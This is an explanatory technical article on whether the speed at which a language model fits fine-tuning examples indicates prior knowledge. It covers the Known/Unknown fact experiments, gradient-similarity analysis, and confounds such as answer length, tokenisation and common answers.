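# Fitting speed as evidence of prior knowledge in language models, and what confounds it

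## Why is fast fitting taken as a sign of prior knowledge?

Fitting speed is how soon a language model reproduces a given training example during fine-tuning. Researchers measure it by counting the training steps or epochs until the first correct answer, or by how fast the model's error on the example falls. They often treat fast fitting as a sign of prior knowledge, meaning information about the specific answer that the model held before fine-tuning. They reason that strengthening an association already in the model should take fewer repetitions than building one from nothing. Experiments on factual questions partly support this. Whether speed can serve as evidence about a particular answer also depends on what else makes an example quick to fit.

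### Tokens, loss and epochs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, and facts that appear there often enough have a lasting effect on its parameters. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a chosen set of examples, such as questions with reference answers. One pass through the set is called an epoch. The training program takes the examples in batches and adjusts the parameters once per batch. Each adjustment is called a step.

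Each adjustment aims to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a question $x$ with an answer $y$ made of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the loss is

$$\ell(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, a token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 1/2, and 6.9 if the model gave it 1/1000. It adds nothing only if the model gave it probability 1.

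When the program computes the loss, the condition to the right of the bar contains the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have produced different ones. This is called teacher forcing. For example, the answer to "What is the capital of Toledo District?" is "Punta Gorda". Given "Punta", "Gorda" may be easy to predict and add little to the loss, even if the model would have started its own answer with "Belmopan".

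Tests of what the model can answer have it generate an answer. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every position, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely ones come up. Exact match counts the output as right only if it equals the reference string. An example is "fitted" once the model passes this test on it.

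### Elicitation and teaching

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score in two ways. It can bring out knowledge or skill the model already has (elicitation), for instance by getting it to answer in the format the scoring requires, or it can add knowledge or skill the model lacked (teaching).

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* why safety researchers want to distinguish a model's latent capabilities from those that training has to teach it. A latent capability may take very little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources could do it. Teaching a new capability takes more resources, and the amount is easier to predict. A test before training may not help, since a model with a latent capability and a model without it can start from the same score. Donoway and colleagues add that accuracy and loss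 curves do not cleanly separate the two cases either, because both measures improve with more data in either case. Fitting speed is attractive in this situation partly because anyone who keeps a log of the training run can easily compute it.

The distinction between eliciting knowledge and teaching it matters when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned large pretrained models on labels produced by smaller models, as a stand-in for humans supervising more capable systems. The students consistently beat their supervisors. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and an extra term in the loss, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual assumption that the strong model already has good representations of the task, which the supervisor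 need only elicit. If the student instead learns the task from the labels, it also learns the supervisor's errors. In the experiments in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), the strong model learned to copy the weak model's mistakes, which reduced its accuracy. Burns and colleagues score the outcome as (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak), where the ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels. As the research group EleutherAI points out, a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, errors included, scores 0. If supervisors could see during training which labels the student fitted because it already knew the answer, they would have some warning of when elicitation gives way to copying.

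### Ways of measuring speed

The most direct measure of fitting speed is the epoch at which a model first answers correctly. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) used it in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* to study 800 medical terms paired with their codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of clinical signs. For example, the code for "ataxia" is HP:0001251. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 20 epochs, tested it after each one, and recorded when it first got each code right. For groups of facts, they also computed a velocity, the share of the group that the model newly got right per epoch. Experiments on forgetting use a similar measure. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which studied speech models that had lost an earlier language, measured how many training steps a model needs to return to a fixed accuracy.

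A second approach is to measure the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss on an example falls per step or epoch, without checking whether the answer is right.

The third measure is the area under an example's loss curve, calculated by summing the loss on that example just before each update on it. A small area counts as fast fitting. Summing the losses across a whole dataset, with each example counted once just before the model trains on it, gives the prequential code length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) divides this total into a floor, which is the loss that remains under the final model, and the area above the floor, which corresponds to what the model had to learn during training.

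These measures can disagree. Suppose the training examples include two people's birthplaces, each answer is a single token, and the probability of each right answer changes as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Before training | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna: probability | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Vienna: loss | 1.20 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
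| Quito: probability | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Quito: loss | 6.91 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 0.51 |

In the Vienna example, greedy decoding gives the right answer only after epoch 3, because a strong rival, Berlin, starts at a probability of 0.50 and is still at 0.43 after epoch 2. Quito has no strong rival, so its probability of 0.30 after epoch 2 is already the highest, and the model answers correctly one epoch sooner. Quito is also faster by slope, since its loss falls by 3.91 in the first epoch, compared with 0.18 for Vienna. But Vienna is faster by cumulative loss, as the losses measured before each of the three epochs sum to 3.09 for Vienna and 11.11 for Quito.

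The model had substantial information about the Vienna example at the start, but two of the three measures rank it as the slower one. The slope is especially prone to this because a loss that begins at 1.20 cannot fall by 3.91. A claim that a model fitted something "quickly" is incomplete unless it states which measure was used.

### The 2024 experiment on Known and Unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied what happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it did not learn in pretraining. To do this, they had to measure the model's prior knowledge of each example, and their method is now commonly used.

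Gekhman and colleagues took their facts from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries of the database Wikidata into short questions. Each entry links a subject to an object by a relation. For example, the entry that links Paris to France by the relation "country" becomes "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". They trained on 12 relations and kept 7 others for a separate test. They dropped questions with more than one correct answer and removed any overlap of subjects or objects between training and test questions. They used PaLM 2-S, the middle of the five sizes of Google's PaLM 2, in its base version without instruction training.

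The sorting procedure is called SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues wrote ten prompts. Each prompt showed the model four randomly drawn solved questions of the same relation, followed by the question itself. Under every prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question and more than 15 million model runs over the dataset. They scored all the answers by exact match and used the results to sort the questions into four categories.

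| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right under all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right under some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, a sampled answer right at least once | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
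| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The first three categories make up the Known examples. One right answer in 170 attempts is enough for an example to count as Known. Gekhman and colleagues defend this low threshold by arguing that a model that sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact.

The "Unknown" label is also an estimate, because a fact may be in the model and still fail to surface in 170 attempts. One way to check is to fine-tune the model on other facts and see whether the missing one surfaces. Gekhman and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models correctly answered at most 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions, none of which had been in the training data. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the same categories to two other models and a different set of questions, trained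 the models only on MaybeKnown facts, and then categorized all the facts again. Of the facts that had started as Unknown, 3.4 percent moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown for Qwen2-7B and 8.3 percent for LLaMA3-8B. Some of this is sampling noise. Li and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the model's ability to connect the facts it trained on with others, but facts that were in the model all along would produce the same result. The label is therefore right for most examples, though its error rate varies with the model.

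Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on datasets of 6,142 examples each, varying the proportion of Unknown examples while keeping the mix of relations constant. They updated all parameters for 50 epochs in batches of 128, or 48 steps per epoch and about 2,400 in total. By the end the model reproduced every training answer, but Known and Unknown examples took different amounts of time to learn.

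Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. At that point, the model had fitted most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones in every mixture. Learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower led to the same conclusions.

The result that gave the paper its title concerns what happens afterwards. As the model went on to fit the Unknown examples, it began to fail on test questions that it could have answered from its old knowledge. A model trained on Unknown examples alone scored 37.5 percent on the test set if training stopped at the development peak and 25.8 percent after 50 epochs. On HighlyKnown test questions the fall was from 95.6 to 55.8 percent. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall score, 43.6 percent, and almost no decline with further epochs. A linear regression over all the mixtures and epochs summarizes the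 pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $N$ counts the examples of each kind that the model has fitted and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. The equation accounts for 86 percent of the variance in test accuracy. Each Unknown example that the model fits costs about as much as a Known one gains.

These results all come from one model, a limitation that Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to the effort of sorting the facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy on HighlyKnown training facts was near perfect in the first few epochs, and the models fitted Unknown facts later.

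### From slow to unknown, and from fast to known

Gekhman and colleagues found that the model was slow to fit the Unknown examples, which are the ones likely to contain new facts. They inferred that language models struggle to acquire new facts through fine-tuning and mostly learn to use knowledge from pretraining. They used sampling to determine what the model already knew, and treated fitting speed as an outcome rather than as evidence of prior knowledge.

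The same curves also suggest that if a model was slow to fit the answer to a single example that nobody has sampled, it probably lacked the fact. This inference is only as reliable as the pattern that Known examples fit fast. It fails when the model had the fact but the answer is hard for any learner to reproduce exactly, such as a long name with an unusual spelling.

People more often want to use the converse rule, that if a model fitted an answer quickly, it already had the knowledge. Work on forgetting relies on a version of this rule. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that robot-control models regained an apparently lost task after a few fine-tuning steps, and takes the quick recovery as evidence that the knowledge had survived. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) offers firmer support. Models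 that had gone through unlearning, a procedure meant to remove a capability, relearned it quickly. A fresh network trained to copy the unlearned model's behaviour relearned it much more slowly, although the two behaved alike at the start. Both networks were given the same material, so the material can't explain the difference in speed, but it might when one network fits two different examples.

The converse rule does not follow from the finding that Known examples fit fast. It needs another premise, that Unknown examples seldom do. In the data of Gekhman and colleagues this was true as well, since the model had fitted few Unknown examples by the development peak, and a quickly fitted example from an even mixture was therefore probably Known. The trouble is that the premise belongs to that set of questions and has to be established again for any other. In terms of odds,

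$$\frac{P(\text{Known}\mid\text{fast})}{P(\text{Unknown}\mid\text{fast})}=\frac{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{Known})}{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{Unknown})}\times\frac{P(\text{Known})}{P(\text{Unknown})}.$$

Suppose that half of the examples in a dataset are Known, and that the model fits 90 percent of the Known examples and 10 percent of the Unknown ones within two epochs. Then nine in ten of the quickly fitted examples are Known. If we replace the questions with others that have shorter and more uniform answers, so that the model fits 60 percent of the Unknown examples in the same time, the share falls to six in ten, only slightly above the 50 percent base rate, although the model still knows half of the answers. Surface ease, meaning the properties that make an example quick to fit whatever the model knew, has this effect because it raises the denominator in the rule, $P(\text{fast}\mid\text{Unknown})$.

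The last factor, the proportion of Known examples, can be just as misleading, as the medical codes show. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi credited the model with latent knowledge of a code if at least one of 50 samples from the original model was correct. Codes with latent knowledge took 2.9 epochs to learn on average and the others took 11.4, a clear gap. But the first group was small. The model learned 98.4 percent of the codes with latent knowledge, 69.7 percent of the others and 71.9 percent overall, which implies that only about 60 of the 800 codes were in the first group. Around epoch 4, the model was learning 9.7 percent of the codes without latent knowledge per epoch, or roughly 70 codes, more than the whole first group. Anyone who saw the model learn a code at that stage, far earlier than average, and concluded that it had already known the code would have been wrong more than four times in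 five. A cut-off at the first or second epoch should be more accurate, but the training curve alone is not enough to determine where to put it.

Fast fitting can also occur without prior knowledge. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar with rules at several levels, suppressed some of the rules by fine-tuning on a version without them, and then restored them by training on the original grammar again. It measured relearning time as the number of steps until a network used the deleted rules at a rate of 0.45, compared with 0.5 in the grammar itself. At levels 2 to 4, networks that had not been fine-tuned for too long recovered the rules faster than randomly initialized networks learned them, so speed did reflect earlier learning. At the lowest level, however, the randomly initialized networks needed very few steps, and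 the networks that had once mastered the rule took longer because training first had to undo the suppression. Someone judging by speed alone would have picked the wrong network as the one that had learned the rule before.

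## What determines how fast an example is fitted?

Fine-tuning changes a model in many small steps, and at each step every example in the batch affects the model's answers to the others. An example can therefore fit quickly either because the model started close to the answer or because training on other examples moved it closer. Calculating the effect of a single step separates these influences.

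### One gradient step

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the reference answer of example $i$, so that the loss on the example is $-\log p_i$. The gradient $\nabla\log p_i$ lists how much $\log p_i$ changes per unit change in each of the model's parameters $\theta$. In plain gradient descent, the training program adds up the gradients of the examples in the batch and moves the parameters in that direction:

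$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\sum_{j}\nabla\log p_j .$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. (Many programs average over the batch instead, which only divides $\eta$ by the batch size.) If the step is small, we can treat $\log p_i$ as a linear function of the parameters, and its change is the product of its own gradient and the step:

$$\Delta\log p_i \approx \eta\sum_j \nabla\log p_i\cdot\nabla\log p_j .$$

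It helps to take the size of the error out of the second gradient. Let $m_j=\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$ be the log-odds of the reference answer. By the chain rule $\nabla\log p_j=(1-p_j)\,\nabla m_j$, so

$$\Delta\log p_i \approx \eta\sum_j s_{ij}\,(1-p_j),\qquad s_{ij}=\nabla\log p_i\cdot\nabla m_j .$$

The factor $1-p_j$ is the remaining error on example $j$, which is near 1 when the model gives the answer almost no probability and near 0 when it has fitted the answer. The gradient similarity $s_{ij}$ is large and positive if changing the parameters to make answer $j$ more likely also makes answer $i$ more likely. The sum includes example $i$ itself. The same step changes the log-odds of answer $i$ by $\Delta m_i\approx\eta\sum_j k_{ij}(1-p_j)$, where $k_{ij}=\nabla m_i\cdot\nabla m_j$ is a similarity with both error terms removed.

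*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses a decomposition of this kind to study how training on one response changes a language model's probabilities for others. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives the full derivation. In that derivation, the error is a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, and the similarity is a matrix called the empirical neural tangent kernel. The formula above keeps only the part that concerns the reference answer. The decomposition also works token by token under teacher forcing, and the sum then runs over every token of every answer in the batch.

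The thesis illustrates the similarity term with an experiment on handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 also made the network more likely to answer "4" for an image of a 9, but hardly changed its answer for a 0.

### Causes of speed

The starting probability of the answer determines how far the model has to go. For an example that no other example affects, adding up the steps gives the approximate number needed to reach a probability of 1/2 from a starting probability $p_0$ below that:

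$$N\approx\frac{1}{\eta k}\left(\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}+1-\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right),$$

where $k$ is the example's similarity to itself. With $\eta k=0.1$, the model needs about 14 steps from a probability of 0.30, 79 steps from one in a thousand and 148 from one in a million. The dependence is logarithmic, so making the answer a thousand times less likely at the start does not even double the time in the last comparison.

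Prior knowledge affects speed most directly through this starting probability. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi suggest that latent knowledge narrows the set of medical codes over which the model spreads its probability, though they call this reading somewhat speculative. But guessing can also raise the starting probability. A model that can only narrow a question down to four equally plausible answers starts at 0.25 and needs 18 steps.

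Fitting an example also requires the correct answer to overtake its strongest competitor, which takes longer for some competitors than for others. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses cases in which the internal vectors for the correct token and its nearest competitor overlap heavily. Raising one then raises the other, and the gap between them grows at a rate proportional to $1-G$, where $G$ measures the overlap. At $G=0.9$, the gap grows at a tenth of the rate it would with no overlap. The correct token rises late, sometimes in one sharp jump, so two answers with the same starting probability can take different amounts of time to fit.

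The number of tokens in an answer matters because exact match requires all of them to be right. The model can't give the full answer until it has learned the slowest token, and a longer answer is more likely to contain a slow one.

Similar examples help each other when $k_{ij}$ is positive, but it is hard to tell which examples these are by reading them. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of texts in Llama-2-7B and found that the similarity of their embeddings, the vectors commonly used to compare meanings, did not predict the similarity of their gradients. Much of what examples share may be superficial. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) applied a gradient step to a late layer of a model while the model read a document. The step shifted the output towards the document's vocabulary, names and formatting. This lowered the loss on the rest of the text but did not help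 the model retrieve facts from it. The experiment changed one layer of a model not trained to use such updates, so ordinary fine-tuning may transfer more.

Two examples interfere when $k_{ij}$ is negative. Questions with similar gradients but different answers pull the same parameters in opposite directions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that after a model learns new facts, the tokens of their answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. The model then fits any other example with the same answer faster, and examples that need a different answer more slowly.

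Only the starting probability is directly tied to prior knowledge, but prior knowledge can also affect fitting speed indirectly, because pretraining shaped the gradients too. In the unlearning experiment described earlier, the unlearned model and its imitator started with about equal errors, so under the first-order formula, the difference in their relearning speed must come from the similarity terms. Knowledge that a model no longer expresses can therefore still speed up fitting, but an observer can't distinguish this from the effect of a shared format by speed alone.

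### A hundred examples

Suppose a dataset has 100 examples, all with the same starting probability, and every training step uses all of them. Forty examples share an answer pattern and have a similarity of $k_{ij}=0.2$ to one another. The other 60 are singletons, with a similarity of 0 to every other example. Every example has a similarity of 1 to itself.

At the first step, a singleton gets a push of 1 unit, all from itself. A patterned example gets 1 unit from itself and 0.2 from each of the 39 others, or $1+39\times0.2=8.8$ units. Its log-probability rises 8.8 times as much, even though the model had no more prior knowledge of it. With smaller batches, the total over an epoch would be about the same, and 7.8 of the 8.8 units would still come from other examples. A patterned example that came last in the epoch would make most of its progress before the model trained on it.

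If the similarities stay fixed and the 40 examples start at the same probability, they keep this advantage throughout training. With $\eta=0.1$, the approximate number of steps to reach a probability of 1/2 is as follows.

| Starting probability | Singleton | One of the 40 patterned examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 79 | 9 |
| 0.000001 | 148 | 17 |

The model takes 9 steps to fit a patterned answer to which it assigned a probability of 0.001 before training, but 14 steps to fit a singleton to which it assigned 0.30. Ranking the two by fitting speed would therefore wrongly suggest that the model had more prior knowledge of the patterned answer.

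The same sum accounts for interference. If one of the 40 examples has the wrong label, so that its similarity to the other 39 is −0.2, its first push is $1-39\times0.2=-6.8$, and its training answer becomes less likely. That answer becomes more likely only after fitting has shrunk the errors on the other examples. Ren's thesis shows this on artificial data, where predictions for examples with unlikely labels first moved towards the true class and then turned back towards the label. If half of the 40 answers contradict the other half, each example's first push is $1+19\times0.2-20\times0.2=0.8$, less than a singleton's.

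The figures 8.8 and 0.8 are also eigenvalues of the table of similarities. An eigenvector of this table is a pattern of errors across the dataset that shrinks at a single rate, and its eigenvalue sets the rate. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that for very wide two-layer networks trained on squared error

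$$\lVert y-u(t)\rVert^2\approx\sum_i(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t}\,(v_i\cdot y)^2 ,$$

where $y$ holds the labels, $u(t)$ the network's outputs after $t$ steps, and $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Labels that line up with the large eigenvalues fit fast.

By this formula, one step with $\eta=0.1$ in the hundred-example case leaves 12 percent of the error that the 40 patterned examples share, 90 percent of a singleton's error, and 92 percent of the error that differs among the patterned examples. The advantage of 8.8 therefore applies in full only if the 40 examples have the same answer. If they share a template but differ in content, the model learns the template quickly and the content slightly more slowly than it would learn a singleton's.

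Arora and colleagues tested their theory on pairs of image classes, using true labels, random labels and worst-case labels aligned with the smallest eigenvalue. Networks fitted the true labels, which aligned with the large eigenvalues, faster than the random labels, and fitted the worst-case labels very slowly. The networks started from random parameters, so prior knowledge played no part in the difference. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) also found that the labels of real-world datasets align with the large eigenvalues. It seems reasonable to expect the same of language models, but the proof does not cover them.

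### Tests on language models

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, provide evidence that gradient similarity matters in a modern model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks, with 50 to 5,000 examples each, and measured data efficiency by how early performance on each task rose as the amount of data grew. They then tried to predict data efficiency from 32 labelled examples per task, chosen at random from the 10% on which the model was least confident. The median cosine similarity between these examples' gradients had a rank correlation of 0.675 with data efficiency. The model's confidence and the size of its gradients were weaker predictors.

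Je and Raffel also found that tasks with similar accuracy before fine-tuning could need very different amounts of data, which should not happen if the starting point determined speed. However, they measured performance on whole tasks, and a correlation across 30 tasks does not establish how similarity affects a single training example.

Ren's thesis provides evidence closer to the level of individual answers. Ren fine-tuned models of between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 responses and tracked 500 of them, along with rephrased versions that were not in the training data. The probability of the rephrased versions rose early in training, as the similarity term predicts, and fell later as the trained responses took up more of the probability. Ren and Sutherland propose that the same mechanism explains some hallucinations in which a model answers one question with phrases or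 facts from the response to another.

Evidence from consecutive training steps is harder to interpret. *TuneAhead* (2026) reports that convergence is faster and final accuracy higher when gradients point in similar directions from one step to the next, and that contradictory labels or mixed styles make gradients less consistent. But *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), which fine-tuned speech language models on several dialects, found high similarity between adjacent steps both early in training and in some failed runs. Je and Raffel avoid this problem by comparing examples with each other before training.

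### Limits of the linear picture

The derivation assumes the model is linear over one step. Predicting a whole run from the starting gradients also requires assuming that the similarities stay roughly constant, and neither assumption is exactly true.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2022) tested both on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words. They used 16 or 64 examples per class and phrased each task as a fill-in-the-blank prompt. Fine-tuning consistently behaved as the linear picture requires on 8 of the 14 tasks. The criterion was lenient, since a linear model passed if it reproduced at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

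Malladi and colleagues suggest that the failures occurred where the prompt did not resemble anything from pretraining. For question classification, for example, the prompt was only a colon. Their theory guarantees linear behaviour when the pretrained model is already close to solving the task. The linear account is therefore best supported for elicitation and less well supported for facts the model has to learn from scratch, which are the examples whose fitting speed one would most like to predict.

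Later work has not closed this gap. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) obtains linear behaviour by adding a penalty that pulls the parameters towards their starting values, so its results apply to a modified form of fine-tuning. The proofs in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still rely on the first-order approximation, and those about interactions between examples also assume a stable kernel.

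A weaker form of stability may be enough to preserve the order in which examples are fitted. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the similarities in a language model change during fine-tuning, but their directional structure remains stable. If the similarities all grow or shrink together, training speeds up or slows down as a whole, so predictions of the exact epoch fail but the order of the examples stays the same.

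*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* seems to contradict this, because the similarity between gradients from different dialects started fairly high and soon fell to around zero. The two findings may be compatible, because the speech experiment measured gradients of the loss, which include the remaining error. Once a model has learned what the dialects have in common, its remaining errors have less in common. In either case, most of the help from similar examples would come early in training, which is when people look for signs of prior knowledge.

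### Learning rate, optimiser and adapters

In the linear picture, doubling the learning rate halves every fitting time and leaves the order unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues found the same order at every learning rate they tried. But the terms that the derivation neglects grow with the square of the learning rate, so a large rate can also change the order. On a news classification task that a linear model could solve, Malladi and colleagues found that the learning rate with the best accuracy was large enough to make fine-tuning depart from the linear picture.

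Shared patterns also limit how large the learning rate can be. In Arora and colleagues' formula, an error shrinks only if $\eta\lambda$ is below 2. Fitting the 40 patterned examples, with $\lambda=8.8$, becomes unstable at a learning rate of about 0.23, whereas fitting a singleton stays stable up to nearly 2. The largest group of similar examples can therefore keep the learning rate low for all the others.

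Most language models are fine-tuned with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam behaves much like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient, so every parameter moves by the same amount regardless of how many examples contribute to its gradient.

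This can change the hundred-example calculation a great deal. Suppose each patterned example depends on one parameter shared by all 40, with a gradient of $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$, and on one parameter of its own, with a gradient of $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.89$. Each singleton depends only on one parameter of its own, with a gradient of 1. Plain gradient descent moves the shared parameter 40 times as far as one example alone would move it, which gives the ratio of 8.8. The sign-based method moves all parameters by the same amount, so the ratio drops to $0.45+0.89=1.34$. If the shared part is spread evenly over 100 parameters instead of one, the ratio is 5.4. How much a pattern helps under Adam therefore depends on how the network stores it, which cannot be inferred from the similarities alone.

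The sign-based approximation holds only early in training. Malladi and colleagues cite a result that no fixed table of similarities can describe Adam in general when batches are large. Ren's thesis leaves out Adam and momentum (carrying part of earlier steps into the next one). Fitting speeds from runs with different optimisers are therefore not directly comparable.

In theory, low-rank adapters (LoRA) should make less difference. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and, for each one, trains a pair of much smaller matrices whose product is added to it. Malladi and colleagues prove that if plain gradient descent behaves linearly, LoRA with a sufficiently high rank leaves the similarities almost unchanged. This is because the adapter's gradients are random projections of the full ones, and such projections approximately preserve inner products. Je and Raffel's results fit this, since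 they could predict data efficiency under full fine-tuning from the gradients of rank-64 adapters.

The theorem does not cover Adam, or training where the linear approximation fails. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites empirical support for the approximation in pretrained language models, but Je and Raffel chose full fine-tuning because adapters can perform noticeably worse and are more sensitive to training settings. Comparing the fitting speeds of two examples within one LoRA run is more reliable than comparing speeds between a LoRA run and a full fine-tuning run.

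## How do short and common answers speed up fitting?

A model can fit two examples in the same fine-tuning run at very different speeds because one answer is shorter or more common than the other, regardless of what the model knew beforehand. Length and frequency also affect the sampling tests used to find out what a model knew. Fitting speed and the Known label from those tests can therefore agree even when neither reflects knowledge.

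### Length

If a model gets each token right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, then under exact match it gets a one-token answer right 80 percent of the time and a five-token answer right about 33 percent of the time ($0.8^5$).

By the same arithmetic, the model takes more epochs to get a long answer right for the first time. Suppose that in each epoch it learns half of the tokens it hasn't yet learned, regardless of which answers they belong to.

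| | One-token answers fitted | Five-token answers fitted |
|---|---|---|
| After epoch 1 | 50% | 3% |
| After epoch 2 | 75% | 24% |
| After epoch 3 | 88% | 51% |
| After epoch 4 | 94% | 72% |

The model fits half of the one-token answers in one epoch and half of the five-token answers in three, although it learns individual tokens equally fast in both groups.

Real answers are seldom this hard to fit, because their tokens, like those of "Punta Gorda", are not independent. A five-token name may contain only one or two tokens that the model can't predict from the question and the preceding tokens, and those determine how long fitting takes.

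Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, tested this with strings of random letters, about which a model can have no prior knowledge. They trained models from the Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 families on the same string for 100 epochs. Longer strings were harder to memorise, but only if every letter was an independent draw. When the researchers made a long string by repeating a short one, only the length of the short one mattered. Cutting a long string into pieces within the same batch made no difference to the speed, so what mattered was the total number of independent tokens the models had to store.

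Speicher and colleagues measured the share of tokens that the model got right, so their results don't include the added penalty from exact match. They also found that the models learned the tokens of a string in no particular order. The rank correlation between a token's position and the epoch in which the model learned it was mostly between −0.1 and 0.1. The last missing token can therefore be anywhere in the answer, and a model that has learned nearly all of a long answer still scores zero on it under exact match.

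There is less evidence for natural text. *Schrodinger's Memory* (2024) fine-tuned five small models on Chinese poems for 100 epochs and reported that longer poems were harder to recall, but longer poems may differ from shorter ones in other ways.

Length can't explain every difference in speed. All the medical codes in the experiment by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi consist of the same prefix followed by seven digits, so the gap in speed between codes with and without latent knowledge must have another cause.

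### Tokenisation and averaging

An answer's length in tokens depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Tokenisers usually keep common words whole and split rare names into fragments, so rare answers tend to contain more tokens. When two answers differ in length, the one that looks better fitted can depend on whether a researcher adds up or averages the loss over each answer's tokens.

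Suppose a model gives the one-token answer "France" a probability of 0.40. The answer to another question is a rare surname in five fragments, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. A second tokeniser cuts the same surname into two fragments, and we assume that the probability of the whole name stays the same. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Tokens | Summed loss | Average loss per token |
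|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Surname, first tokeniser | 5 | 3.25 | 0.65 |
| Surname, second tokeniser | 2 | 3.25 | 1.63 |

Summed loss puts the model much closer to "France". Average loss makes it seem closer to the surname, because four easy fragments dilute the loss on the hard one, even though the model would produce the surname only 4 percent of the time. With the second tokeniser, the average ranks "France" first again. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) describes the same dilution in long reasoning texts, where many routine tokens lower the average loss. The sum is the safer measure for single facts because it corresponds to the probability of the whole answer, but it still makes long answers look harder.

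The way a training program averages the loss also affects fitting speed. If it averages over all tokens in a batch, each token has the same weight, so a long answer has more total weight than a short one. If it first averages within each answer, each token in a five-token answer has a fifth of the weight of the token in a one-token answer. Under plain gradient descent, the formula for a single example then gives about 395 steps instead of 79 for a token in the five-token answer that starts at a probability of 0.001. Adam would cancel much of this slowdown for parameters that only that token affects. Two laboratories that average the loss differently could therefore train the same model on the same data and get different results for which examples it fits first.

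### Common answers

Fine-tuning quickly makes common answers more probable for every question of the same type. In a set of 100 birthplace questions, for example, 20 might have the answer "London" and 80 might have answers that occur once each. A model that has no information about any of these people can lower its loss by making "London" more likely for every birthplace question. All 20 London examples reinforce this change, much like the 40 patterned examples in the earlier calculation. The model soon answers "London" to all 100 questions, so the training log shows the 20 London examples as fitted almost at once.

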